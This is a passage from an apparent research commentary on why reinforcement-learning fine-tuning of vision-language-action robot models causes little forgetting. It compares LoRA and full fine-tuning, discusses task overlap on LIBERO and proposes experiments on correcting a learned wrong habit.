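| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

The rank-512 adapter changed the weights in almost as many directions as full fine-tuning but caused hardly any forgetting, so low rank is not what protected the old skills. Hu and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning changed some layers much more broadly than others, and suggest that this unevenness overwrote old knowledge. But full fine-tuning also changed the weights about ten times as much in total, which could explain the damage just as well.

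The learning rate might be responsible for that. In their main experiments, every method used the same rate, and full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one than LoRA. If they kept the same rate when they removed LoRA, the updates may have been too large. Shenfeld and colleagues report little forgetting from reinforcement learning even though it changed the weights in every direction, so training all of a network's weights does not always destroy old skills. Repeating the LIBERO experiment with several lower learning rates would show whether LoRA is necessary.

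Small weight changes do not guarantee against forgetting either, since their size predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment. Which weights change and how the changes alter the policy also matter. For a CoinRun agent, a tester could compare full fine-tuning and LoRA at the same success rate on relocated-goal levels, and report the KL divergence on original levels for each.

LoRA did not prevent the VLA from learning, perhaps because reinforcement learning provided little information to store. An attempt that ends in success or failure provides at most one bit, so 50,000 attempts provide at most 50,000 bits, while the adapter had about 100 million weights. Demonstrations contain far more information per episode, which may help explain why LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning in Schmied and colleagues' experiment.

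#### Overlap between the tasks

The LIBERO tasks resemble one another. In LIBERO-Object, for example, the robot repeats similar picking and placing movements with different objects. Training on a new task may therefore help maintain the skills for old ones. Training on earlier tasks raised success on tasks the model had not yet trained on, by 3.9 points in LIBERO-Spatial and 7.1 in LIBERO-Object.

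Overlap between tasks is not enough to prevent forgetting, because the supervised version forgot almost everything on the same tasks. Overlap may still be necessary for reinforcement learning to work so well over a long sequence. The drawer test suggests that a less similar skill can also survive, at least when the robot learns only one new task. A stronger test would train a VLA on many tasks with one kind of movement and then measure its performance on a very different kind.

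A VLA also has the advantage of receiving an instruction that specifies the task, which a CoinRun agent does not get. The VLA can therefore learn to respond differently to the same scene depending on the instruction.

### From a new task to a wrong habit

Hu and colleagues suggest that as models grow, forgetting may stop being the main obstacle to continued learning. Their results support this for policies that already succeed fairly often. Before reinforcement learning, the model they tested succeeded in about 57% of its attempts at the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, so it could improve by repeating what had worked.

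A wrong habit may be harder to correct without moving far from the original policy. Suppose an agent that has passed a coin turns back only 1% of the time. If turning back is the only right choice, the distance to the nearest perfect policy in that situation is $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$, compared with 0.11 for an agent that is right 90% of the time. On-policy training still favours solutions close to the original policy, but the nearest one in this case is far from it.

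Researchers could test this by training a VLA on demonstrations in which the target object is always on the left of the table, so that it learns to reach left whatever the instruction says. They could then correct copies of it with the object on the right, using either demonstrations or reinforcement learning, with and without LoRA. Finally, they could test each copy on new scenes with the object on the left, and on tasks with drawers, to see whether the large model still resists forgetting when it is fine-tuned to correct a habit.
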